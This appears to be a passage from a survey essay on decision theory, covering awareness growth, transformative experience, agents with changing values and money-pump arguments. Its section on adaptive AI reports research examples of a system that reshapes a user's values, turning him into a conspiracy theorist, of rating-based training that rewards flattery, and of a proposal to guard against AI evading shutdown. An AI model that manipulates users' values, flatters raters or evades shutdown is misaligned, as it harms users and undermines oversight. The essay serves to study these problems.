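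Columbus discovered a new result, because before sailing he could consider drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding an unknown continent. The physicists who produced the first nuclear chain reaction discovered a new act, a new way to cause explosions and generate electricity. The theory also covers people who wrongly rule out a link between an act and a result. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not realising that the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever were breeding in the water.

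The rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. It follows mainly from an axiom that if two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, the agent must rank them as it did before the discovery. Suppose state s has a probability of 0.6 and state t has 0.3. The agent is then indifferent between a half chance of a prize if s is true and the same prize for certain if t is true, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the agent discovers new states in which both bets pay nothing, then by the axiom it must still be indifferent, so s must still be twice as probable as t.

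Another axiom requires the agent's attitudes to familiar lotteries to stay the same. Schipper and Ma tested this axiom in an earlier experiment and could not reject it, although the subjects became aware only of additional outcomes in some lotteries.

The name "reverse Bayesianism" is apt because, if the agent later learns that none of the new states is true, updating by Bayes' rule restores its old probabilities. The theory doesn't determine how probable the new states are. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either, and that we can infer both from preferences. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can also rule out an old state.

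### The blight

Suppose the grower reads about a blight, gives it a probability of 0.2, and learns that it makes planting pay −60. The blight might live in a third kind of soil that the grower had not known about. This would be an *expansion*, which adds a new case alongside the old ones. The two old cases were equally likely and must stay equally likely, so each gets a probability of 0.4.

The blight might instead strike only crops in suitable soil. This would be a *refinement*, which divides an old case. Reading about the blight gives the grower no reason to revise the probability of "soil suits", which stays at 0.5 but is now split into 0.3 without blight and 0.2 with it.

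| | Soil suits, no blight (100) | Soil does not suit (−60) | Blight (−60) | Value of planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 20 |
| Blight is a new case | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Blight divides "soil suits" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −12 |

The grower should plant if the blight is a new case but not if it divides "soil suits". More generally, if the blight has probability b, planting is worth 20 − 80b if the blight is a new case and 20 − 160b if it divides "soil suits", so planting stops being worthwhile when b reaches 0.25 or 0.125 respectively.

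So a theory of growing awareness has to specify which kind of growth has occurred and which old cases lose some of their probability. If the blight struck both kinds of soil equally often, it would divide both cases, and planting would be worth 4, as it is when the blight is a new case.

Reverse Bayesianism alone does not settle this. Before the discovery, "the soil suits the crop" and "planting would pay 100" were true in exactly the same cases. Afterwards, the first can be true and the second false, because a blight may strike suitable soil. Planting is worth 4 if the grower keeps the old odds between success and failure from bad soil, but −12 if the grower keeps the old odds between suitable and unsuitable soil. The grower can keep both sets of odds only by giving probability 0 to a blight that strikes only suitable soil.

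### Are the old odds worth keeping?

Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no formal rule can choose between these answers. In one example, a guest is staying in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. The guest then realizes that there might be another tenant. It seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, at 0.4 each if the other tenant gets 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

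In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If they give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, the probability of a lion should fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and the probability of heads should stay at 0.5.

The two examples have the same old probabilities and the same logical structure, but we want to preserve different odds in each, so something else must explain the difference. Mahtani suggests that people have attitudes even to possibilities that have never occurred to them. A guest who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised. This difference is hard to explain if neither had any attitude to the possibility beforehand. If these attitudes count as probabilities, many apparent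 cases of growing awareness are just ordinary learning. This is plausible for the flat, and perhaps for blight, but much less so for Newton and photons. Mahtani does not try to extend the account to radically new concepts.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson make a different objection, that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose your partner claims to be working late but is seen entering your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both possibilities.

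The same thing can happen when a discovery only divides possibilities the agent had already considered. Someone wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy might realise that its language could be easy or difficult. They expect easy language because they think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and they associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to them than before.

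A natural response is to preserve old odds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to them. Mahtani considers a version of this restriction proposed by Steele and Stefánsson. It works for the tenant example but not for the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so under the restricted rule Stonehenge is irrelevant to the odds between them, and those odds stay equal. Tails, which includes both the lion and Stonehenge, would then be more likely than heads even though the coin is fair.

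Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, responds to critics of his broader theory, which includes a general version of reverse Bayesianism. His main argument for the rule is that learning a list was too coarse gives no reason to change one's mind about the items on it. A forecaster who thinks cold, cloudy weather has a probability of 0.2 should still think so after realising that the air might be humid or dry. A forecaster who thinks cold rain is four times as likely as cold snow should still think so after remembering that there might be mist instead. These examples are persuasive because humidity and mist seem irrelevant to the old comparisons, whereas the surprise party is relevant.

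Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first revises its list of possibilities, then extends its probabilities to the new list. The grower would first settle whether the blight belongs to a third kind of soil or attacks crops in suitable soil, and only then calculate the new probabilities. This correctly locates the difficulty, but the agent must now do most of the reasoning before the rule about odds applies.

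Someone might similarly answer Steele and Stefánsson that the agent first adds the surprise party without changing the old odds and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this second step would be hard to justify, because the agent seems to learn nothing further.

Doubts about the old probabilities cause another problem. In an example adapted from Schipper, the grower is 90% confident that the two kinds of soil are equally likely and 10% confident that suitable soil is twice as likely, and acts on whichever single view seems most credible. After hearing of the blight, the grower thinks of ten ways to extend the first view to cover it and gives each 9% confidence, but thinks of only one way to extend the second and gives it 10%. The grower therefore switches to the second view, although their total confidence in each original view has not changed. The switch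 depends on acting on a single view, since a grower who averaged over all of them would keep the old odds, at least if the blight only splits old cases into finer ones.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, asks whether the usual arguments for Bayes' rule also support a rule for growing awareness. He finds that arguments that support the same rule for new evidence support different rules for growing awareness. Reverse Bayesianism therefore looks like a sensible default for someone who sees no connection between a discovery and their old opinions, but not a general requirement of rationality.

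### Leaving room for the unknown

A grower who suspects that the list is incomplete can add a state called "something else". Suppose it gets a probability of 0.2 and the two kinds of soil get 0.4 each. If planting is worth x on average when something else happens, its expected value is

0.4 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 + 0.2x = 16 + 0.2x.

If not planting is still worth 0, the grower should plant as long as x is above −80. Hearing about the blight later would divide "something else" into blight and whatever remains, so what looked like an expansion of the possibilities would be a refinement of them.

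The philosopher Chloé de Canson thinks all growth in awareness is like this. On this account, the agent gets better at telling apart possibilities that its beliefs already covered, and orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Canson also argues that an agent should always give a positive probability to the claim that there are relevant possibilities it has not thought of.

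It is harder to find numbers for a state that the grower cannot describe. The Encyclopedia reports that Grant and Quiggin later suggested using induction from past surprises. Suppose farmers in the valley have tried twenty new crops, four of which met with something unforeseen and had an average result of −50. The grower could then give "something else" a probability of 0.2 and set x at −50, which makes planting worth 16 − 10 = 6.

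This is reasonable if future surprises will resemble past ones, but the worst surprises may be unlike anything in the valley's records. The grower could also favour plans that are easy to reverse, much as Kreps's diner prefers a restaurant with more on the menu. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that unknown possibilities may differ only in degree from those we understand imperfectly. The grower, for example, has only a rough idea of what "soil does not suit" includes.

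Binmore doubts that a single probability is appropriate just after a surprise, and proposes using the old probabilities only to set limits. Suppose the blight strikes only suitable soil. A good crop then requires suitable soil without blight, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of a failure anything from 0.5 to 1. Binmore would score a gamble using a weighted average of the upper and lower limits. With equal weights, a good crop counts for 0.25 and a failure for 0.75, so planting is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 60 = −20. The grower needs no opinion about how common the blight is to do this calculation, but it also ignores any reason to think the blight is rare.

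### Limited foresight in a decision tree

A decision can also be too large for an agent to think through, even if it knows all the rules. Chess players know every legal move but can look only a few moves ahead. *Preference at First Sight* (Liu, 2016) models this with a *sight function*, which specifies the continuations an agent can see from each point in a decision tree. The agent applies backward induction to the part it can see, makes one move, and looks again. It also needs to value unfinished paths, because its view may stop before the end of the tree.

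Better foresight does not always lead to a better result. In Liu's example, Alice goes left or right at each of two steps, and we can give the four possible paths values that match her preferences.

| Path | Value |
|---|---|
| Right, then right | 4 |
| Left, then left | 3 |
| Right, then left | 2 |
| Left, then right | 1 |

Suppose that at first Alice sees only "left, then right" and "right, then left". She prefers the second, so she goes right. She then discovers that she can go right again, does so, and gets 4. Suppose instead that she also sees "left, then left" at the start. That is the best path she sees, so she goes left and ends up with 3.

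This does not contradict Good's theorem about free information, which assumes that the agent knows every option from the start and only has to find out which state is true. Alice sees all of one branch but only part of the other, and she compares them as if she saw all of both. If she suspected that there was more on the right branch, she could assign a value to the unseen path, but she could not work out that value from the part of the tree she sees.

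## Agents whose values change

A grower who has thought of all the possibilities can still be unsure which values to judge them by, because the grower may one day care more about the birds in the hedge than about income. Expected utility theory requires a utility function, but doesn't determine whether it should be the grower's present one.

A fixed preference relation over histories can easily represent predictable shifts in taste, but it needs further assumptions to deal with two other kinds of change. People can't know the value of some experiences until they have them, and those experiences may change what they care about. People also deliberately try to acquire values, as when someone takes a class to learn to love classical music.

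### Tastes that shift predictably

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. Suppose lemon gives 8 units of pleasure on Monday and 4 on Friday, while chocolate gives 5 and 9. Lemon on Monday followed by chocolate on Friday is worth 8 + 9 = 17, and the opposite order is worth 5 + 4 = 9. The person prefers the first history all week, because they always value pleasure from food and only its source changes. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used the same approach in 1977 to explain addiction and the effects of advertising without assuming that anyone's basic tastes change.

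Scoring each moment by how far an agent gets what she wants at that moment works less well for deeper values. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her given her present values. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. By this scoring, she should join the police. Pettigrew objects that this pays too little attention to her current values, since she would have to accept any change of values, however drastic, that left her slightly more satisfied.

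Scoring moments separately can also undervalue long projects. Chinara wants to have written a novel, but expects to stop caring about this once she finishes. She would never have a finished novel while she still wanted one, so by this method she shouldn't start, though Pettigrew thinks writing it would be perfectly rational.

### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that change people's core preferences and teach them something they could not have learned any other way. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. Paul (2019) asks whether anyone should make such an irreversible choice on the testimony of existing vampires. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent, and her argument about it goes roughly as follows.

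1. To use standard decision theory, an agent must assign a value to each outcome.
2. People deciding whether to have a child usually want to base the decision on what being a parent would be like for them.
3. They can't know what it would be like until they become parents.
4. So they can't assign a value to becoming a parent, or compare it with remaining childless.
5. Parenthood may also change what they value. Even if they knew how much they would value it afterwards, they might value it much less now, and the theory does not say which value to use.

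Paul concludes that people cannot rationally choose whether to have a child in the standard way. She allows that they could choose rationally on other grounds, such as wanting an heir.

Paul's argument applies to people who use utilities to decide what to do. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, points out that it does not affect theorists who regard utilities as only a summary of preferences. Someone who prefers having a child has that preference whether or not they know what parenthood is like. The argument therefore challenges whether people can use the model, but not whether it is formally adequate.

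According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, several philosophers reject the third premise, arguing that people can learn a good deal about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling or watching friends become parents. Paul replies that parenthood is no longer transformative for someone who has learned enough in this way. This reply protects the premise, but it also means the premise applies to fewer people.

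Others accept the third premise but deny that the fourth follows. Suppose everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, though none can describe the experience. It seems rational to look, even without knowing what it is like.

Pettigrew develops this reply for cases in which people's reactions differ. He includes the agent's utility function in the states of nature, so a prospective parent can be uncertain about it just as they can about the weather. Suppose 70% of parents in a survey value parenthood highly and 30% do not, and a prospective parent has no other evidence. If the high value is 10, the low value is −5 and remaining childless is worth 4, having a child has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. This is more than 4, so this person should have a child. Their position is much the same as that of Kreps's diner booking a restaurant.

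Paul answers that a choice made in this way is not authentic. She thinks people making such personal choices should assess their preferences from their own point of view, and she compares relying on other people's reports to obeying a moral code one does not accept. Pettigrew replies that the prospective parent uses the survey to learn about themselves. Unlike someone who simply deferred to the majority, they would stop relying on the survey if they found out that the parents in it differed from them in every other way.

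The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul differently. Suppose half of mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't *know* that her chance of a miraculous experience is 50%. This matters if rational choice requires knowledge, but expected utility theory requires only a probability.

Pettigrew's reply seems to succeed against the fourth premise. Paul's appeal to authenticity raises a real concern about how people should live, but it doesn't show that they can't assign an expected utility to parenthood. The fifth premise is harder to answer. Someone could be certain that they would love being a parent, prefer now to remain childless, and still not know which of these facts should decide whether they have a child.

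### Big decisions and aspiration

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised this problem in 2006. She used the term "big decisions" for irrevocable choices that change a person's core beliefs and desires, and argued that they are not subject to ordinary standards of rationality. The person's standards differ before and after the choice, and the person may approve of the standards they hold at each time.

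People often don't face such a decision, because the change comes gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a couple who smile at each other, have coffee and then have dinner. None of these steps is transformative, but decades later their priorities may be completely different. Each step may be easy to justify by the values they have at the time, even if they would have rejected the final result at the start.

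The philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who want their values to change, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate the music. This student acts for the sake of a value they grasp only partly, and expects to understand their reason for taking the class better as they continue. A student who takes the class only to get a good grade, by contrast, is pursuing something they already value. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, observes that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit tacitly separate an agent's reasoning from what the agent then does. On Callard's view, the student who wants to appreciate music is still working out the reason while practising and listening.

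A preference relation can rank taking the class above not taking it. We can also treat the student as uncertain how much they will come to value the music, as Pettigrew does with the prospective parent. But the student would probably refuse a pill that made them love advertising jingles just as much, so a high later utility can't be all they want. A ranking of histories can distinguish a love of music that comes from understanding from one that comes from a pill, but the student has to make this distinction before fully understanding what they hope to appreciate. The model can therefore represent the student's choice more easily than it can explain why the student expects their present ranking to need correcting.

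### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to combine the values that a person has at different times. In a blog post, Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, says that he treats himself as "a corporate entity", made up of selves with different values. Each self assigns a utility to the whole history, not just to the part it lives through, and the person chooses by a weighted average. In symbols,

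U(h) = Σ βₜ · uₜ(h),

where uₜ(h) is the utility that the self at time t assigns to history h, and βₜ is the weight of that self. Chinara can now write her novel, because each of her selves during the years of writing values the history in which she finishes it.

Suppose the grower is choosing between conserving the soil and farming intensively, and gives weight w to the later self and 1 − w to the present self.

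| Option | Value to present self | Value to later self | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve the soil | 2 | 10 | 2 + 8w |
| Farm intensively | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3w |

Conserving is better if 2 + 8w is greater than 6 − 3w, which is true when w is above 4/11, or about 0.36. With equal weights, conserving is worth 6 and farming intensively is worth 4.5.

The grower may not be sure that their values will change. If there is a 40% chance they will stay the same, the expected value to the later self is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for conserving the soil and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 for intensive farming. The grower should then conserve the soil only if w is above about 0.61.

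The change in values may also depend on the choice, as it does for Aneri. Suppose the grower will come to care about the birds only by conserving the soil. After years of intensive farming, the grower would still have their present values and would rate that history at 6, so intensive farming is worth 6 whatever the weights are. The later self who would rate it at 3 exists only if the grower conserves. Conserving is therefore better only if w is above 1/2.

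### Where the weight comes from

The example gives the threshold for w, but not w itself. Burri (2022) explains in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that, in Pettigrew's theory, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. The grower can therefore rationally choose either option.

The threshold also depends on how we scale the later self's utilities. Halving both, to 5 and 1.5, leaves that self's preferences unchanged but raises the threshold from 4/11 to 8/15, or about 0.53, so a grower who weighs both selves equally switches to intensive farming. The weight w therefore has a definite meaning only if we put the utilities of different selves on a common scale. Pettigrew proposes ways to do this, but Paul doubts that comparing utilities between selves is meaningful. She also objects that his method treats a person's future selves like other people, when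 the difficulty is how to see them as oneself.

Pettigrew's advice about w, which goes beyond what rationality requires, is to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example in their values and memories. This protects people from alienation, though he acknowledges that it can also make them parochial. Burri tests the advice on two examples. Fernando wants to commit 10% of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. Pettigrew's advice favours the present self in both cases. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory also allows this, so Burri finds its practical guidance limited.

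Weights based on closeness also change as the person does. Suppose the grower always gives a weight of 0.7 to the self who is choosing and 0.3 to the other self. Today conserving is worth 4.4 and farming intensively is worth 5.1, so the grower plans to farm intensively. In ten years the weights are reversed, so conserving is worth 7.6 and farming intensively is worth 3.9. The grower follows the same rule both times but ranks the histories differently, and so may abandon the plan. To rule this out in general, the weights must not depend on when the grower is choosing.

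The grower's preferences about preferences might supply the weights, but Pettigrew has two objections to this approach. In his example, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to letting such wishes decide. Pettigrew's first objection is that wishes about values can change along with the values. Someone who becomes a parent may come to value family above friends and also be glad to have this preference. Appealing to still higher-level preferences meets the same problem. His second objection is that someone whose values conflict with their wishes about those values could just as well revise the wishes as the values.

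To make a single choice, the grower needs only a present opinion about how much the later self matters, but to follow a consistent policy over a lifetime, the grower needs an unchanging preference. If w stays constant, the grower has a fixed ranking of histories that include the grower's changing values. A fixed preference relation can therefore represent an agent whose values change, but only if the agent's attitude to those changes stays the same.

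Some people would set w at zero. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Ulysses could expect to be glad of the ropes once the song was over. The Russian is much less clearly entitled to overrule his later values, because he may hold them for the rest of his life.

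### Shaping another person's values

Later approval is sometimes a poor test of a choice. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love the child so much that she will prefer having had that child to having had any other. She can be almost sure that she won't regret conceiving now, but this seems no reason to do it.

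The problem is worse when someone else makes the choice. Advocates of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, often consider a nudge legitimate if the person nudged approves of it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew responds to this concern by proposing to judge nudges by his weighted average instead, which again raises the question of how to set the weights.

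AI systems that adapt to their users face the same problem at every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a Markov decision process in which the AI's actions can change both the world and the user's reward function. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his original views.

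If we score each step by Bob's values at the time, leaving him alone for three steps gives a total of 30, while showing him conspiracies at every step gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard with seven others. The table also includes Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one.

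| Whose values count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's values at each step | The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The user's values at the end | The AI does so even if there is only one step |
| The user's values at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| The values the user would have had without the AI | The AI pushes Derek into a life he hates |
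| The user's values at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The AI often can't do anything, and can't help users improve their values |
| The user's present values, looking one step ahead | The AI offers clickbait that later destroys the user's trust |
| One set of values chosen as authoritative | Someone has to choose it, and it may still favour pushing Derek |
| All the values the user might come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as its doing nothing | In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies |

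The last standard can forbid influence that most people would welcome, even though it looks safest. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she will want it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Bob's, so the standard again permits only inaction. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the numbers must recommend the same action in both cases.

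More information about the users' values would not solve this, because in the model the AI's designer already knows all the values that Bob and Diana might have and how each act would change them. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has chosen a standard, we can turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process by including the whole history, with the user's changing values, in the state. A fixed preference relation over histories can therefore represent any of these standards, but it does not help the designer choose between them.

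Some existing systems implicitly use the riskier options. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using the user's values at each step. Companies often train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading the answers. This is closer to using the raters' values at the end, and it may reward flattery.

Later work has tried to identify which changes in values are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change while they give feedback to an AI. Their later answers should count for more if they are thinking the questions through, but if their answers vary at random, a training method that tolerates noise is better. A designer therefore has to find out why the answers changed before deciding how to use them.

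*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, has a more specific test for when an AI has distorted someone's values. It does not count a change as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. Requiring reflection is useful because many cases of manipulation would fail that condition, but the feeling of authenticity is a weaker criterion, since Bob might feel entirely authentic as a conspiracy theorist.

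In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider the last standard in the table too conservative and regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. One limit restricts conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values. Another restricts how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole history when judging it by their final values. These limits could permit the nudge for Diana. But an AI can meet the second limit by changing the final values, so other limits must rule out manipulation, and someone must decide how strict they should be.

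Holding users to their old values is not a safe alternative. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that strongly aligns people with their past preferences will suit them less and less as society changes.

How long an influence lasts also matters. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a language model as a thinking partner. The model did not mention values or argue for any position, but participants' priorities shifted towards personal concerns about as much as they do when researchers deliberately try to change them. The shift was strongest just after the conversation and had receded by the next task. A rating collected at the end of a conversation may reflect values that the user will hold only briefly. Asking again later would help with a temporary shift like this one, but not with Bob's, which lasts as long as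 the AI keeps showing him conspiracies.

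## Whether a model that can fit any behaviour says anything

Adding detail to outcomes has let decision theory accommodate the mother's coin toss, the hitchhiker's promise and the people whose values an AI changes. Since the method has worked in all these cases, one might suspect that it would work for any behaviour.

If an outcome consists only of a pizza and a sum of money, and people prefer more money to less, expected utility theory rules out the behaviour of the pizzeria customer who kept paying a cent to swap one pizza for another. Describing outcomes this coarsely makes the theory testable, but it also means that a customer who simply enjoys watching the waiter run counts as irrational, as does the mother who tosses a coin. If outcomes can include the running and the toss, both people maximise expected utility, but then it is hard to think of any behaviour the theory rules out.

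### An agent that always wiggles its arm

A robot that wiggles its arm whatever happens, and does nothing else, could consist of a motor and a battery. Suppose every history in which the arm wiggles at every moment has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0. Constant wiggling then has an expected utility of 1 whatever the robot believes. No history is worth more than 1, so no plan can do better, and the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser.

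The same trick works for any plan π:

u(h) = 1 if every act in h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Following π yields a utility of 1 for certain, and any plan that might depart from π has a lower expected utility. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no choices in a row can act in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each is uniquely best according to some utility function. If we learn only that the agent maximises *some* utility function over histories, we can't rule out any of them.

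Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that a second way to fit any behaviour is to adjust the probabilities we attribute to the agent. Suppose we know that a grower cares only about money, yet the grower plants in hopeless soil every spring. We can still describe the grower as maximising expected utility if we assume that the grower is certain, each spring, that the soil has improved.

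These constructions fit what an agent actually does, which is only one series of choices out of the many it might have faced. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among all lotteries over a given set of outcomes, and many such preferences violate its axioms. The axioms therefore rule out some preferences, but only once we have specified the outcomes and learned more about the agent's preferences than a single series of acts reveals.

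### Money pumps and how to escape them

The money pump that caught the grower with the sack of wheat has versions that are harder to escape. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of an academic in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000;
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

She prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the preferred option offers more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. She starts with A, and a corrupt dean makes her three offers.

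1. She pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. She pays $20 to swap C for B.
3. She pays $20 to swap B for A.

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

If she knows in advance that there will be exactly three offers, she can avoid this. She foresees that accepting the second offer would lead her to accept the third and end up with A at a total cost of $60. She would rather have C at a cost of $20, so she stops after the first swap.

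Gustafsson therefore changes the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The dean first asks for $20 to end the conversation and let her keep A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap A for C. She would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. She prefers A to B even at that price, so she pays to keep a contract she already had.

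She can escape this version too if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps she considers "A for $20, when I could have kept it for nothing" worse than B, though she would pay $20 for A in other circumstances. In that case she refuses the first offer, takes B, and pays nothing.

The pizza customer benefits from the swaps by enjoying them, but Bales describes an agent that could benefit without enjoying the swapping itself. It swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Perhaps it likes bananas best at the first moment, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third. If each new item is worth two pence more to it at that moment than the one it gave up, it pays three pence in total for six pence worth of benefit.

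### Must everyone else lose by their own standards?

Many writers on AI have argued that agents who do not maximise expected utility will lose by their own standards. Yudkowsky (2017) gives a popular version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He objects to circular preferences because people who have them follow *dominated strategies*, meaning that some other strategy would have done strictly better by their own standards. He accepts that there is no disputing tastes, and he doesn't object to these preferences merely because they fail to fit some textbook mathematics.

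One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people, and $10,000 on training nurses in hygiene, which will save about a hundred. If he pays for the transplant and refuses the other two, he could have saved 102 more people for much less money. If no rearrangement of his budget would save more lives, his choices must fit a single price per life, apart from complications when an option needs more money than he has left. Robert need not have a price in mind, and may find the idea repellent.

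The argument also applies to someone with several aims. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. No consistent rate of exchange between apples and oranges fits her trades.

Yudkowsky presents such results as part of a "large family of coherence theorems", which together imply that an agent who avoids dominated strategies acts as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that a machine much more intelligent than people would look coherent to them, because they would be unable to spot its remaining mistakes.

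Both examples assume in advance that only lives matter to Robert and only fruit matters to Alice. If Alice loved haggling, she would be in the same position as the pizza customer.

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected instead that the supposed theorems do not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's connect certain axioms with expected utility, but neither is about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose money overall, but these arguments constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms, but they need further assumptions that might be false.

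One critic answered with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall, then it can't be willing to pay for every step of a cycle. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is far less than requiring the agent to maximise expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, since an agent that can't compare two worlds may have no price for moving between them.

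Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone who prefers neither of two things may be indifferent between them or may have a *preferential gap*. We can tell which by slightly improving one of the things. A person who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with their long-lost wedding album probably still can't if we add a dollar to the egg.

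This person could lose money by swapping the egg for the album, and then swapping the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up paying a dollar for an egg they already had. Thornley proposes that they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would then keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg they gave up. According to Thornley, this rule defeats every money pump for completeness, and anyone who knows what offers are coming can follow it without acting against their preferences.

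Gustafsson rejects rules like this because they violate separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on options that are no longer available. Once the person holds the album, they can no longer get the egg without losing a dollar, and they do not consider the album better than the egg minus a dollar. Hammond's argument for expected utility also depends on separability. Thornley replies that he wants to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, whereas Gustafsson wants to establish what rationality requires. A system could follow the rule whether or not it had a good reason to at the second choice. This seems right about prediction, since we can't infer from separability what designers will build.

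Other critics noticed that the rule gradually fills in the missing preferences. A person who has given up the egg for the album acts as if the album were better than the egg minus a dollar. Thornley agrees that after turning down a wide enough range of options, such an agent would act as if its preferences were complete, but says this might take a very long time or never happen.

Some researchers consider violations of the axioms useful. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) discuss the common practice of training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Someone who finds two answers incomparable but has to pick one may pick differently the next time, and their choices will then count as irrational in a system that assumes complete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues also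 want shutdown instructions to have lexical priority over an AI's other tasks, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for evading shutdown. This priority violates continuity. Their proposals give designers a reason to want an agent that violates the axioms, though they don't show that it would avoid every loss.

### Bales's analysis

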